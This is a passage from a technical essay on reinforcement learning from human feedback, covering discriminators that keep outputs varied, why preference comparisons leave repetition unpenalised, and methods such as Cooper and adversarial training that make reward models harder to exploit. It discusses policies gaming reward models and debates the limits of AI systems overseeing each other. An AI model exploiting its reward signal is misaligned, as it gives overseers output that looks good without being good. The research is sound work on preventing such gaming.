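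Repetitive chords may fit every melody well, so a more accurate reward for harmony would not remove the incentive to play them. The discriminator can penalize them because real accompaniments are more varied. It judges a whole sequence, so it can detect repetition within a piece from a single sample, whereas detecting repetition across photographs requires more than one photograph. Adding the discriminator made the policy's output more varied and a better fit for the melody, both in simulations and in a study with expert musicians. Of the experiments described here, this one gives the most direct evidence that a co-trained evaluator can preserve variety in a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

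### Retraining without real examples

GANs learn from real images, GAD from a teacher's answers, and the accompaniment system from existing music. Most uses of RLHF have no such collection of ideal outputs, so developers can retrain the reward model only if they have another way to determine which of the policy's new answers are good.

People can provide that information by comparing the new answers, but these comparisons do not make the reward model sensitive to repetition. Suppose the policy gives answers $i$ and $j$ with probabilities $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, and people prefer $i$ with probability $w$. With $d$ again the difference in scores, comparisons between the two contribute to the reward model's loss in proportion to

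$$\pi_i\pi_j\big[w\log(1+e^{-d})+(1-w)\log(1+e^{d})\big].$$

The policy's probabilities multiply the whole expression, so they affect how much data the reward model gets about this pair but not the best score difference, which is $\log\big(w/(1-w)\big)$. If people consider A and B equally good, an ideal reward model will keep giving them equal scores even after the policy has switched almost entirely to A.

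The discriminator responds to repetition because its labels record which model wrote each answer. Preference labels only record which answer someone liked better, so retraining on new preferences can correct an inflated score for long or nonsensical answers, but the policy can still repeat one good answer. To prevent that, people would have to judge groups of answers, or the developer would have to add a separate reward for variety.

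New comparisons also repeat any systematic error in the judgments, such as typicality bias. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments treat the gold model as the truth and so leave out any mismatch between labels and what people actually want. They suggest this mismatch may account for most of the difficulty.

For mathematics, a program can supply some of the labels for retraining the evaluator. *Cooper* (2025) trains a policy and a reward model together. Programs that check answers by fixed rules may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, but the answers they accept are nearly always correct. Cooper pairs accepted answers with negative examples and keeps training the reward model on the pairs. This reduced exploitation of the reward model, but raised the average accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters by only 0.54 percentage points. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether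 the model kept several ways of solving a problem.

Another approach is to find the reward model's mistakes before the main policy can exploit them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a separate policy to write unusual, low-quality answers that earn high scores, then adds these answers to the reward model's training data as negative examples. Reward models trained this way were harder to exploit, and policies trained against them did better. Juneja and colleagues use a related method for reward models that score each step of a solution, training a generator to write convincing errors.

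Image classifiers provide some support for this strategy. A participant in the 2022 discussion noted that training classifiers on deliberate attacks protects them from such attacks much more effectively than training on ordinary data. But the search targets answers whose scores are too high. It does not target a good answer that a policy repeats too often, because that answer's score is correct.

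The search also needs a way to identify bad answers that score highly. If the reward model were the only judge, every high-scoring answer would count as good, and retraining would reinforce the model's mistakes instead of correcting them. An independent judge reduces this risk only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the reward model's.

The same difficulty led to the doubts about AI systems that check each other's work. The participant who questioned whether GAN collapse was well understood imagined some systems reporting flaws and others arguing that those reports were misleading. People would have to settle these disputes to provide labels for further training. The participant compared this to people with no knowledge of software supervising senior engineers building Amazon, and thought that success would depend on the size of the gap in expertise.
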